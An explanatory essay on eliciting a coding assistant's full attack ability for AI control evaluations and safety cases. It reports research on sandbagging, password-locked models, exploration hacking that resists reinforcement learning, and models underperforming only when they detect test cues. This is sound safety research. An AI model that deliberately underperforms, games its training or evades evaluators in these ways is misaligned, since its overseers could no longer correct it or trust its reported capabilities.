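If the coding assistant writes the flaw itself, the risk estimate depends on its effort, no matter how good the red team's plan is or what evaluators assume about timing. The three main ways to get a model to do its best are to prompt a version of it that complies with any request, fine-tune the model (train it further) on demonstrations of good work, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Prompting requires only instructions. Fine-tuning requires someone who can already do the task, and reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

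### Prompting a model that complies with any request

Developers can train a copy of a model to be *helpful-only*, meaning it follows even harmful instructions. The red team gives this copy the plan, some tools and as many hints as the team likes, and keeps the highest success rate. The same copy can be used in many tests, so this is usually the cheapest method.

Redwood Research says that a developer who wants to rely on prompting alone has to list the ways the model might underperform, argue that helpful-only training removes most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely. Sandbagging is the hardest to rule out, since the model may do it only on the attack test.

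To argue that sandbagging is unlikely, a developer can check whether the model is able to come up with the idea of sandbagging, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it is oddly bad at something it should find easy. Redwood points out that a model that holds back on a few tasks may leave a noticeable gap, while one that holds back on many has to keep doing so despite all the engineers trying to make it more useful. But this argument only helps when people know roughly how good the model ought to be. They would be suspicious of an assistant that writes excellent billing code and terrible tax code, but they might not notice it holding back when asked to hide a rounding error, because nobody knows how good it should be at that.

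The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game shows the risk of relying on prompts. One team built five models, and another looked for the sandbaggers among them. Taylor and colleagues report that the second team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, some of which should have made no difference, such as Bible verses. Many of these prompts raised the scores of honest models at least as much as those of the sandbaggers. Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, improved less than some honest models did. A red team that tries every prompt it can think of and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about whether the model is trying.

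Training the models to stop refusing didn't help either. Refusals of harmful requests fell to nearly zero, but neither sandbagging model got better at the tests, and most scores dropped. Earlier studies had restored hidden skills this way, perhaps because their training tasks were much closer to the tests. Compliance seems to be separate from effort, so a model that has learned to accept requests may still carry them out badly.

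Published results can hide this difference. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models, it recommended reporting refusal rates before and after training, and saying which failures were refusals and which came from a lack of capability. This helps detect harm aversion, but a sandbagged attempt would still be counted as a lack of capability, because a model that deliberately writes a clumsy flaw hasn't refused.

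### What training has to achieve

A developer who can't rule out sandbagging can train the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research breaks the case for this into claims that all have to hold:

1. **Training works against the underperformance.** If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
2. **The training signal punishes underperformance.** When the model holds back, it gets a lower reward or matches the demonstrations less well.
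3. **Training removes what it punishes.** Afterwards, the model's score is close enough to what it could do in deployment.

A red team can support the first claim by dividing a pool of tasks at random between training and testing, but this is less reliable when the pool is small. With thousands of tasks, anything the model does in one set should also appear in the other, but a red team may have only a handful. Suppose it has ten kinds of flaw, trains the assistant on five chosen at random and tests it on the rest, and the assistant holds back on one kind. There is a 50% chance that this kind appears only in the test. Training would then give the assistant no practice on that kind, and its low score would look like an ordinary weakness.

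The red team could put all ten kinds in both sets, but then the training may teach the assistant a new skill. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, could learn to misbehave whenever the year 2024 appears in a prompt. Success after such training wouldn't show that the original model had the skill. Assuming that it did would overstate the risk, which is safer than understating it, but a company might then reject adequate checks.

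Developers make this trade-off in practice. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b adversarially on biological and cyber tasks to simulate what an attacker might do with it. METR advised using biological training data closer to one of the tests, and OpenAI added laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. OpenAI wanted to know what people could turn the model into, so teaching it new skills was part of the aim. In a control evaluation, the same training could give the assistant skills that the deployed version lacks.

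The second claim fails when the red team can't tell a good attempt from the best one. A grader who only checks that the invoice is wrong gives a clumsy flaw and an ingenious one the same reward, so the assistant loses no reward by being clumsy. With demonstrations, the claim fails if the assistant could do better than the person who wrote them, because it can match them perfectly and still perform below its best.

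There is a fairly good reason to believe the third claim. A sandbagging model has to reason something like "this is a test, so I should do badly". Training can improve its results just by removing that reasoning, which should take few examples because the change is simple. Developers can remove refusals with very few examples, probably for the same reason.

Redwood nonetheless lists several ways this approach could go wrong. A red team may not be able to get enough demonstrations, even for a simple change. Training may also fail to remove rare sandbagging, which hardly affects average performance but could occur on the only task that matters. If the assistant holds back on one training task in 1,000, making it try every time would raise its success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and training is not that precise.

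Developers might also be unable to elicit some abilities that training never produced directly. For example, a future model that had practised learning from its own experience only over days might be able to do so over a month of work. If developers couldn't train the month-long ability, they couldn't train the model to show it either.

More speculatively, a model might interfere with its own training by arranging to perform terribly if its goals change, so that training penalizes every small step towards new goals. Redwood doubts this would work and notes that developers could disrupt it by adding noise or training only some parts of the model.

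### What demonstrations guarantee

When a red team has good demonstrations, fine-tuning gives it something close to a guarantee. If d is the level shown in demonstrations of roughly the right kind of task, and i is the highest level at which the model can imitate them, Redwood Research argues that the trained model should reach at least the lower of the two:

min(d, i).

Suppose an expert's planted flaws get past the checks 40% of the time, and the assistant is trained on those flaws. If the assistant then succeeds only 25% of the time, that is the more reassuring result, because it probably couldn't have reached 40% before training, at least by working the way the expert does. If it succeeds 40% of the time, evaluators learn only that it is at least that good, and it might have been capable of 60% all along.

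The guarantee also requires that the model behave in the test as it did in training. A model that recognises its own writing might match human demonstrations during training, then hold back again when it writes code from scratch. Redwood suggests mixing human passages into the model's own output at irregular points, so that the model can't tell which kind comes next. Evaluators could also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good work and how well it produces it.

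Researchers can check the guarantee if they know in advance what a model is hiding. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to restore the good performance without the password, and could measure exactly how much of it they had failed to recover.

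The models worked on programming problems, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, critiques of faulty code and a small artificial task. When the answer was a long piece of text, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a single-letter answer carries so little information.

Demonstrations may fail to draw out a model's best effort because they are too weak or because the model can't imitate them well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weak model, the locked models outperformed that model but stayed below their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. On critiques of faulty code, even good reference answers left a large gap, probably because the models couldn't imitate their style well. Demonstrations in the models' own style almost closed the gap. A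 human-written flaw could have the same drawback, since it may be excellent but hard for the assistant to copy.

Demonstrations of subtle attacks are hard to get, because a programmer who spends a day on each flaw will produce only five in a week. The problem is worse for models that reason at length before answering, since a full demonstration would include pages of reasoning that few red teams have time to write by hand. Taylor and colleagues add that imitating another model's reasoning could disrupt the style a reasoning model has developed for itself.

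A red team may be able to produce examples more easily with a weaker model it trusts. If 5% of that model's flaws work and get past a copy of the checks, 100 attempts will yield about five usable examples. Redwood Research similarly proposes that developers train the untrusted model on the best of many attempts by a trusted one. This makes the demonstrations much better than the weaker model's average attempt, though never better than its best. The method assumes that the red team can tell which attempts succeeded.

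### One demonstration in the auditing game

In the auditing game, people tested fine-tuning on larger models without knowing which ones were sandbagging. Both sandbagging models started as the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One, Cedar, imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on nearly every kind of test. The other, Oak, held back only on hacking puzzles, and only when the prompt listed its tools in the usual format. Changing the indentation of that list acted as a password that restored its full performance.

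Without training the models, the searchers were right only about Oak, and said they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. For the second round, they chose a single transcript for a test, in which a Claude Opus model solved a problem that the suspect model had found difficult. They trained the suspect model on this transcript repeatedly and kept the best-scoring version.

Cedar improved sharply on every test where it had been sandbagging, and each time it ended up performing better than it had with its password. The searchers now identified it correctly and cleared one honest model they had previously suspected.

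They misjudged Oak, however. They ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking puzzles, so they trained Oak on other tasks and checked whether Oak's hacking improved. It didn't, so they concluded that Oak was probably honest. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one solved hacking puzzle, and its success rate rose by about 35 percentage points.

Training on other tasks had worked for Cedar. After training on one example of a science question, its success at hacking puzzles rose by 17 points, and it played noughts and crosses perfectly. Cedar was probably sandbagging on science questions too, so training on the example could correct that. Oak was already trying on everything except hacking, and training on an example from any other task did not change its behaviour on hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations of one skill could unlock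 others, even those locked with different passwords, but in that case too the demonstrated skill was itself locked.

This is a reason not to train the coding assistant only on ordinary programming or other kinds of attack. If it holds back only when asked to plant subtle flaws, the red team needs to train it on examples of such flaws.

The game also shows how training can overstate what a model was hiding. Oak's score rose by 13 points with the password and by 35 points after one example, so most of the larger gain wasn't hidden skill as the game measured it. The honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by ten points on science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models became almost unbeatable after one example, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

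These gains made sandbaggers hard to identify, but that matters less for a control evaluation, where the evaluators want the assistant's best performance and don't need to know why it was worse before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train on examples of the test itself to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals or reasoning. Their sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model by reflex and may not have understood that they were underperforming. This could have made them harder to catch, since they had no reason to write anything incriminating, but it also means they didn't adapt when someone tried to train them. A model that sandbagged deliberately might perform well when it suspected it was being trained and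 hold back elsewhere.

### Why reinforcement learning needs the model's cooperation

If nobody can write good demonstrations, the model has to produce its own. In reinforcement learning, the assistant would write many flaws, the red team would score them, and training would make the high-scoring kinds more likely. The assistant could become better at writing flaws than anyone on the red team, which fine-tuning on human examples might not achieve. But it would learn only from the flaws it tries.

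A common method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, makes this easy to see. The model attempts the same task several times. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group, the attempt gets an *advantage* of

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

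Suppose the assistant writes eight flaws, and one gets past the checks and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.5 and each of the others about −0.35, so training pushes the assistant towards what worked. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing about how to succeed.

A weak model can get stuck like this because it may never stumble on a good attempt, while a model that knows what a good attempt looks like can get stuck deliberately. If a model makes a good attempt once in 100 tries, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain one, and training can build on those. If it makes one in a million, the red team would expect to need about 125,000 groups to see the first.

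*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this behaviour as strategically altering one's exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of training. Under the formal definition, the model must almost never produce the behaviour developers want on some of the training tasks, but it must be able to produce it, as a similar prompt or a small change to its weights would reveal. This ability distinguishes exploration hacking from ordinary failure to learn.

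Their definition covers more than outright failure. A model could improve enough for training to appear to work, but stop short of a score that would worry its developers. It could also earn high rewards while steering towards its preferred way of earning them. A red team therefore can't take a rising reward curve as proof that it has reached the model's limit.

An unwilling assistant can learn from a supplied plan which general approach to avoid, but not which of 50 slightly different rounding errors the checks would miss, so it might still accidentally write one that gets past them. Redwood Research expects exploration hacking to be harder when good and bad actions are this similar, partly because training on a mediocre action may make a better one more likely.

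Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence that such accidents help. Even simple reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in their password-locked models, provided the researchers could recognise good answers and had passable demonstrations to start from. But these models were imitating a weaker model and weren't following a plan to resist training.

### Models built to resist training

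Jang and colleagues built models that did follow such a plan. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to underperform in particular ways on programming tasks related to AI research and on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. They then used reinforcement learning to reward good performance, much as an evaluator would.

| Task | How the model underperformed | What reinforcement learning did |
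|---|---|---|
| Writing fast code for graphics chips | Wrote poor solutions | Performance stayed well below normal for over 500 steps |
| Biology questions | Chose any wrong answer | Accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% |
| Biology questions | Chose the shortest answer | Accuracy stayed flat |
| General programming, strong training to underperform | Wrote code that ran but had logical errors | Little change |
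| General programming, weak training to underperform | Wrote code that ran but had logical errors | Score rose to two or three times its starting level |
| Biology questions with a search tool | Searched for vague, unhelpful terms | Accuracy fell |

In the general programming and search experiments, the models underperformed only when there was a sign that they were being tested. For programming, the sign was a line of code that loads Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. The strongly trained model passed about 65% of the checks on its code without that line and about 20% with it. Its performance on the other tasks stayed normal throughout. For biology, the sign was a tag that marked the question as part of an evaluation. The model learned to answer better without the tag and worse with it, even though correct answers earned more reward in both cases.

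The results for the biology questions without a search tool are probably the most instructive. A model that tries to choose any wrong answer varies its answers across attempts and occasionally chooses the right one, which earns a reward that training reinforces. A model that tries to choose the shortest answer usually gives the same one on every attempt, so its rewards are equal and training has nothing to reinforce. The shortest-answer strategy resisted training even though the model followed it only about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the wrong-answer strategy. It usually resisted training with larger groups of attempts too, but failed in one run after about 500 steps. Consistency across attempts therefore seems to matter more for resisting training than being wrong every time.

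Just telling the model to underperform didn't work nearly as well. On the graphics-chip task, a model given only an instruction to do badly returned to normal within 100 steps. This is mildly reassuring about models that might decide to resist midway through training, although a larger model could be better able to keep resisting.

The kind of reward also made a difference. Jang and colleagues found coding tasks with many small checks harder to resist than multiple-choice questions. Code can pass some checks and fail others, so attempts differ in score even when all are poor. A red team could use this by rewarding the assistant for how far its suspicion score falls below the threshold, instead of only for getting through. The assistant would then have to control small differences between bad attempts as well as avoid good ones.

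Fine-tuning on demonstrations undid all the conditional locks that Jang and colleagues tried it on. The biology model with the search tool went from 80% to 98% accuracy on tagged questions after ten training steps, matching a normal model trained with reinforcement learning. The programming models returned to their normal level after about 80 steps for the weak version and 100 for the strong one. The programming demonstrations came from a smaller model of about four billion parameters, and Jang and colleagues kept only its good attempts. This is encouraging for a red team that hopes to use a weaker trusted model in the same way. However, Jang and colleagues could identify good attempts by running tests, and a red team has no test that simple for whether an engineer would notice a flaw.

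The two methods might therefore work better together. Redwood Research suggests that a few outside demonstrations could get a resisting model to make some better attempts, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. But it worries that the model might learn to stop holding back only on tasks that resemble the demonstrations. Redwood also proposes training several untrusted models at once, so that if one tries a good approach, developers can train the others on it. The models would have to coordinate to keep that approach hidden, which is harder when there are many ways to hold back and easier when they all know which one action to avoid.

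Another method, adding random noise to a model's weights, takes fewer resources but has had mixed results. Noise normally makes a model worse, but a moderate amount temporarily improved Jang and colleagues' programming model when it was underperforming, presumably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the model's abilities. In the auditing game, noise improved scores by an average of about 9% where models were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't. Taylor and colleagues judged this too inconsistent to rely on. At best, a red team might use an unexpected improvement to decide where to look more closely.

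These models are a limited guide to larger ones. They all came from one model family and had 14 billion parameters, and Jang and colleagues used only one implementation of GRPO. A different algorithm or a longer run might have broken the stronger locks. The models also wrote out their plans to underperform, so another AI model reading their reasoning could easily identify them. Even a monitor that saw only the final code and a short explanation could tell them apart from models that were simply weak. By comparison, Cedar produced nothing suspicious for the human searchers to find.

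### Whether current models resist training by themselves

Jang and colleagues also asked whether ordinary frontier models would do this without special training. They told the models that they were being trained with reinforcement learning and that showing advanced biological knowledge would lead to shutdown or retraining. The most leading prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and explained how to underperform, while the least leading one left the models to work out the implications.

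With the most leading prompt, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, most models that underperformed seemed to do so to avoid revealing dangerous information, and training rarely came up in their reasoning. With the least leading prompt, nearly all the models either answered honestly or underperformed for safety reasons.

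In another version, 12 models received a neutral prompt and found the information by reading files. An AI judge classified 23.3% of runs as exploration hacking when the files contained the most information and 17.9% when they contained the least, somewhat higher than the rates in comparable tests with direct prompts. Many models reasoned about the consequences of training but then answered normally. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models have the reasoning skills needed for exploration hacking but do not tend to act on them.

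That conclusion is reasonable for spontaneous behaviour, but 17.9% isn't a negligible rate for models whose only evidence that they were being trained came from files. The judge also relied on what models wrote in their reasoning, which may not match what drove their answers. Each of these runs was a single episode of underperformance, whereas a model trying to defeat reinforcement learning has to keep underperforming over hundreds of training steps while its weights change. The audit didn't test whether any frontier model could do that.

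A model that gives wrong answers about viruses because it thinks the knowledge is dangerous might also write harmless flaws when a red team asks for an attack, because it thinks sabotage is wrong. The red team would then measure a weaker attack than the model could produce.

### How much carries over to attacks

The negative results seem likely to apply to attack skill too, because they depend on how training works and very little on the subject of the test. If a model never writes the best flaw it can, reinforcement learning can't strengthen that behavior. If it holds back only on subtle flaws, training on something else gives it no reason to change. A model that has stopped refusing to write attacks may still write them badly.

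The fast recoveries are harder to reproduce with subtle flaws. One demonstration was enough for Cedar and Oak, and ten steps were enough for Jang and colleagues' biology model, but in each case someone could supply answers known to be right. A red team has no such answer for a subtle flaw, which has to produce the wrong bill, leave the rest of the program working, keep the suspicion score low and look innocent to an engineer. The team can check the first three automatically and use them as a reward, but engineers' opinions are slow and expensive to collect, and engineers disagree.

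Leaving the engineer out would distort the training, because the assistant might learn to exploit quirks in the weaker model's scoring by writing code that scores well but that any engineer would question. The estimate would then be too high for the automatic check and possibly too low for the engineer. Anthropic had a related worry about letting Mythos Preview practise against a monitor.

The bound on demonstrations applies to attacks in principle, but evaluators can't easily tell whether their demonstrations are better than what the model can do. In a mathematics test, a red team can give the model perfect solutions, so any remaining failures probably come from the model rather than the demonstrations. For planted flaws, the best demonstration is only the best anyone has produced so far, so an assistant that matches it may be capable of more.

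Red teams could test their methods on attack skill by adapting the approach of Greenblatt and colleagues. One group would take a model that writes good flaws, lock that skill behind a password and give the model to a second group, which would try to recover the skill without the password. Redwood Research recommends similar stress tests with several forms of underperformance, because success against all of them would suggest that the method doesn't depend on how the model holds back. However, the second group can only recover skill that the first group has already seen. If the model could write much better flaws than the first group had seen, the teams would wrongly conclude that the elicitation was complete.

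## Combining supplied and elicited parts in a safety argument

The company now has a plan from its red team, a success rate from the trained assistant, and a calculation that assumes good timing. To decide whether to keep using the assistant, the company has to combine these into one argument that someone else can check.

That argument is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible and specific to a context. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. For the coding assistant, the main claim might be that its work on the billing system over the next six months carries an acceptably low risk of undetected flaws. The smaller claims might be that the assistant would not have found a better plan than the red team's, that it was trying in the test, and that the checks in the test match those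 in use.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offered safety cases as one way to do so. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or deployment.

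The September guidelines cover training but not deployment, whether inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. They ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block a run. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists other headings from the guidelines, including worst-case stress tests, dissents and the completeness of the remaining risks. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but would still fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on enumeration, and that concern applies to red teams that enumerate attack plans.

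### Saying what each part rests on

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulation should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For tests of existing models, they discuss whether evaluators have considered every route to harm, whether a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and whether evaluators have elicited the model's full ability.

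Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all of this for misuse by people, though it could take a lot of expertise. They are much more doubtful about harm from a model acting by itself. A model may find routes to harm that people miss, or take one that doesn't require the tested skills. They also find it unclear how anyone could currently justify a claim of full elicitation.

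They wrote mainly about tests of whether a model is too weak to do harm. A control evaluation can also give the attacker the ability in question, as with timing, so the company has one less assumption to defend.

A safety case should therefore label each part of the attack as supplied, granted or elicited, because the label tells a reviewer what to ask. If people supplied the part, the reviewer should ask whether they were good enough. If evaluators elicited it, the reviewer should ask whether the model was trying. For a granted part, the only question is whether the calculation really gives the attacker everything. The record for the coding assistant might look like this:

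| Part | How filled | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Supplied | The plans tried, the runs each received and the results | A better plan that nobody thought of |
| Execution | Elicited | The success rate after training, and how the same training worked on model organisms | The assistant may hold back in a way the model organisms didn't |
| Timing | Granted | Success rates on each kind of task, with fresh runs on the best kind | A still better kind of task missing from the test |

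Without such a record, a company could report that 12% of attacks succeeded, and readers wouldn't know whether a programmer wrote the flaws, the assistant wrote them under instruction, or the assistant thought of everything. OpenAI, for instance, has teams of its strongest models attack its containment systems. From OpenAI's description, the models seem to plan the attacks as well as carry them out. If so, the record would list all three parts as elicited.

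Safety engineers call a doubt that could undermine a claim a *defeater*. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each one with the reason for including it, the assumptions behind it and the damage it could do to the argument. According to the paper, the reasons are especially important when a developer dismisses a defeater, since reviewers can then check the dismissal. For example, if the company decides that the assistant is too weak to sandbag, it should write down why, so that someone can reopen the question when a stronger model arrives.

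Barnett and Thiergart would go beyond disclosure. They suggest that regulators could halt development when a developer's justifications are inadequate, and that work on high-risk systems should continue only if the assumptions very probably hold. Few control evaluations with elicited execution could meet that standard today. Clymer, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on when elicitation bounds risk, is more lenient. He thinks companies that want to keep risk low can make simplifying approximations for now, as long as these are legible and well motivated. Both positions require the company to write down its assumptions, but they differ over what should happen when the reasons for them are weak.

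### One estimate, worked through

Suppose the red team has tried its plans on every kind of billing task and found the kind where its best plan works most often. The assistant then carries out that plan in 100 fresh runs on tasks of this kind, and 12 succeed. Strategy is supplied, execution is elicited, and timing is granted because the calculation assumes that the assistant would always wait for such a task.

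A true success rate above 12% could easily produce 12 successes in 100 by luck. The company can allow for this with the upper limit of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion. If p is the measured rate, n the number of runs and z is 1.96, the limit is

[p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.12 and n = 100, this comes to 19.8%, or about 20%.

The assistant may also have held back. Suppose the evaluators used the same elicitation method on model organisms whose hidden ability they knew, and recovered 80% of it. If the assistant likewise showed 80% of what it could do, its true rate could be as high as

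19.8% / 0.8 ≈ 25%.

The safety case would therefore use a figure about twice the measured one. If the company accepts up to a 20% chance that a single attempt succeeds, the measured 12% passes comfortably, the Wilson limit barely passes and the corrected figure fails. The decision depends on the 80%, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

More runs would reduce sampling error. If 120 of 1,000 runs succeeded, the Wilson limit would fall to 14.2% and the corrected figure to just under 18%, low enough to pass. But more runs wouldn't show whether 80% is right for this assistant.

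The correction assumes that the assistant hides its ability no more successfully than the model organisms did, and that the 80% carries over from their tasks to planting subtle flaws, where nobody knows the best possible result. It also applies the 80% only once, to the overall success rate. If success required three separate steps and the assistant showed 80% of its ability on each, it would have shown only about half overall (0.8³), and the corrected figure would be 39%.

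An average can also hide a bad case. Suppose the evaluators tested five organisms and recovered 95%, 90%, 85%, 75% and 55% of the hidden ability. The average is 80%, but if the assistant resembles the last organism, the figure should be 36%. Using the worst organism is safer, though a company that picks the most pessimistic number at every step may reject adequate checks.

The estimate also depends on what "80% of hidden performance" means. Researchers may measure the share of the gap they closed between an organism's poor performance and its full performance. If the assistant would have managed 5% while holding back, closing 80% of the gap to reach 19.8% implies a true rate of 23.5%. Simply dividing 19.8% by 0.8 gives 24.75%, which is slightly more cautious.

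The 25% also applies to only one attempt. If the assistant can keep trying until the company catches it, the expected number of flaws it gets through is about one third.

### Doubts without a number

None of these corrections covers a plan that the red team didn't think of. The 25% is an estimate for the best plan on the red team's list. If the assistant has a different plan that would succeed 60% of the time, neither the 100 runs nor the tests on model organisms would reveal it.

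A company could add five percentage points for unknown plans, but it would have no basis for choosing five rather than two or 30. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate even quantitative measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. It would be less tidy but more honest to state in writing that the figure excludes unknown plans and describe how hard the red team looked for them.

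*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such doubts in a table of defeaters for the safety case of a company called RobotCorp. One defeater is that an AI may use strategies with no human counterpart, so comparing it with people may understate the risk. The paper notes that many of its defeaters would be fatal to a case resting only on a model's inability, but are less serious here because the case relies heavily on control mechanisms. This is reasonable if the controls would also stop unfamiliar strategies. If evaluators have tested the controls only against plans that people wrote, those tests may understate the risk for the same reason.

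Another defeater concerns the main claim's target of a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. The paper lists as an open problem that nobody derived this number or assessed confidence in it. A target this low would be very hard to support with a control evaluation alone. If an attempt succeeds 25% of the time and the assistant gets only one, the company would have to show that the chance of an attempt is at most 1 in 2,500. A control evaluation provides no evidence of that, because it assumes that the assistant makes an attempt.

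### Testing the weak entries

The company can test the strategy entry by trying the assistant's plans alongside the red team's and recording which succeed more often. If a plan from the assistant succeeds 18% of the time and the red team's best succeeds 12%, the estimate starts from 18%. The red team has also learned that it doesn't plan better than the assistant, so it should worry about any plans the assistant withheld. If the red team's plan does better, the company learns much less, because the assistant may have offered only its poor ideas.

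Comparing the plans found by independent red teams gives a rough estimate of how complete a list is. Suppose one team finds 20 workable plans and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. Together they have found 23 different plans. Ecologists estimate animal populations from similar overlaps, and their simplest formula gives 20 × 15 / 12, or 25 plans in all, so the teams would have missed about two. But the formula assumes that every plan is equally easy to find and that one team finding a plan doesn't make the other more likely to find it. People with similar training tend to find the same plans, which makes the estimate too low. The overlap also gives no information about plans that only a model would think of.

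Outside teams have less reason than employees to write a weak attack, but they may not be able to test execution properly. They would need the model's weights to train it for this test, and a developer may let them use the model only through an ordinary interface. Such a team can strengthen the strategy part of the argument and leave the execution tests to the developer's staff.

Evaluators can test the execution entry by trying their elicitation method on models built to underperform, as researchers did with the password-locked models. Redwood Research recommends building stand-ins for the evaluation and for deployment too, so that evaluators can check whether the result of the stand-in evaluation predicts what the model does in the stand-in deployment.

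Clymer notes that every model in these tests underperforms because somebody designed it to, so real sandbagging may work differently. He thinks a few varied examples would largely address this concern. If the examples support the theoretical case for training, they don't have to resemble the real model as closely.

He also objects that a model might be able to interfere with its own training in ways that no model organism does. This objection is harder to meet because evaluators would have to elicit that ability to test for it, and the model could sandbag on that test as well.

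Stress tests also can't cover skills that nobody has seen yet. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its training recipes only weaken a model, so each model organism is no more capable than the public model it came from. That makes the organisms safe to release, but it limits the tests to skills the original model shows openly.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity might provide separate evidence of whether the model is making a full effort, but a clean result from one should be given little weight at present. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that such detectors vary between models and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

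Even a well-supported record goes out of date. Redwood Research suggests dividing a changing deployment into periods, assuming fixed conditions for each that overstate the danger rather than understate it, and rerunning the evaluation for each period. The labels help show what needs redoing. A new version of the assistant makes the execution entry obsolete and may generate attack ideas that the old one didn't. A new tool, such as a way to keep notes between tasks, can make plans work that would previously have failed. A change to the checks affects everything, because the best plan and the best moment to act both depend on them.

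Repeating an evaluation protects the company only if dangerous improvements happen slowly enough for the next evaluation to detect them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict how large the gap between early warning signs and the dangerous ability will be, or whether there will be one. An evaluation every six months may therefore leave the company relying on an outdated result for most of that time. Repeating the test whenever the model or its tools change is better, but it still can't reveal a weakness that every round of testing shares.

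### How far to trust elicitation

Researchers disagree most about the execution entry. They mostly accept that training makes sandbagging harder, but they disagree about whether a company can rely on that training when a particular model does badly at a particular attack.

Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". He worries less about models cleverly interfering with training than about more boring failures, such as too few demonstrations. On this view, a company should trust its elicitation method as far as tests on similar cases support it, and expect to trust it less as models become more capable.

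In the Redwood Research analysis of strategic underperformance, Shlegeris and Stastny are also highly uncertain overall. They expect careful use of countermeasures to lower the risk of sandbagging substantially, but the result depends on the task. They expect training to remove sandbagging fairly easily where people have good demonstrations. In some other domains they see "little hope" of preventing it. One example is getting a model to reveal a secret signal, because the model knows exactly what to avoid.

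Their hope rests largely on models sometimes doing well by mistake, and on developers making good use of a few such accidents. They also distinguish between changing a model's decision to sandbag in general and changing it only on the kind of task used in training. Cedar and Oak differed in roughly this way in the auditing game, so a developer can't assume that training has changed the model's decision in general.

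Shlegeris and Stastny recommend the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. It holds that existing training methods can nearly always get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it, people can check whether it has been done, and the model isn't vastly more capable than people. People don't have to know how to do the task themselves. For example, someone who can't break into a computer could still recognise a message on its screen that only a successful intruder could have put there.

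The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the ability, so training only has to elicit it, and checking the model's attempts provides the reward. The main argument against it is that the model might deliberately avoid successful attacks during training (exploration hacking), and people who don't know how to break in can't overcome this by writing a demonstration.

One reply is that the model may not know which tasks its developers can do themselves. If it deliberately fails at one they can do, they can train it on their own demonstrations, which may change the goals it was protecting. The model might therefore decide that holding back is too risky. But this protection depends on the model's uncertainty and would disappear if it could tell which tasks its developers couldn't do. The person who first proposed the hypothesis was unsure whether it was true and mainly wanted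 people to investigate it.

The red team can only partly check a planted flaw, because engineers have to judge whether they would notice it. If the hypothesis is right and the red team can get enough of those judgements, a success rate that stops rising during training is probably close to the assistant's best. If the hypothesis is wrong about tasks like this, the plateau could equally mean that the assistant has found a level at which training no longer changes it.

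How much trust is needed also depends on what a developer wants from the model. Someone using a model to find security flaws can tolerate a method with rare exceptions, because each flaw it finds is still useful. But a safety case uses the model's failure as evidence, and the developer can't tell an exception from a model that did its best and failed. Even if the hypothesis held for nearly every checkable task, a company could still be unsure about the one attack it tested, unless it could tell beforehand which tasks were exceptions.
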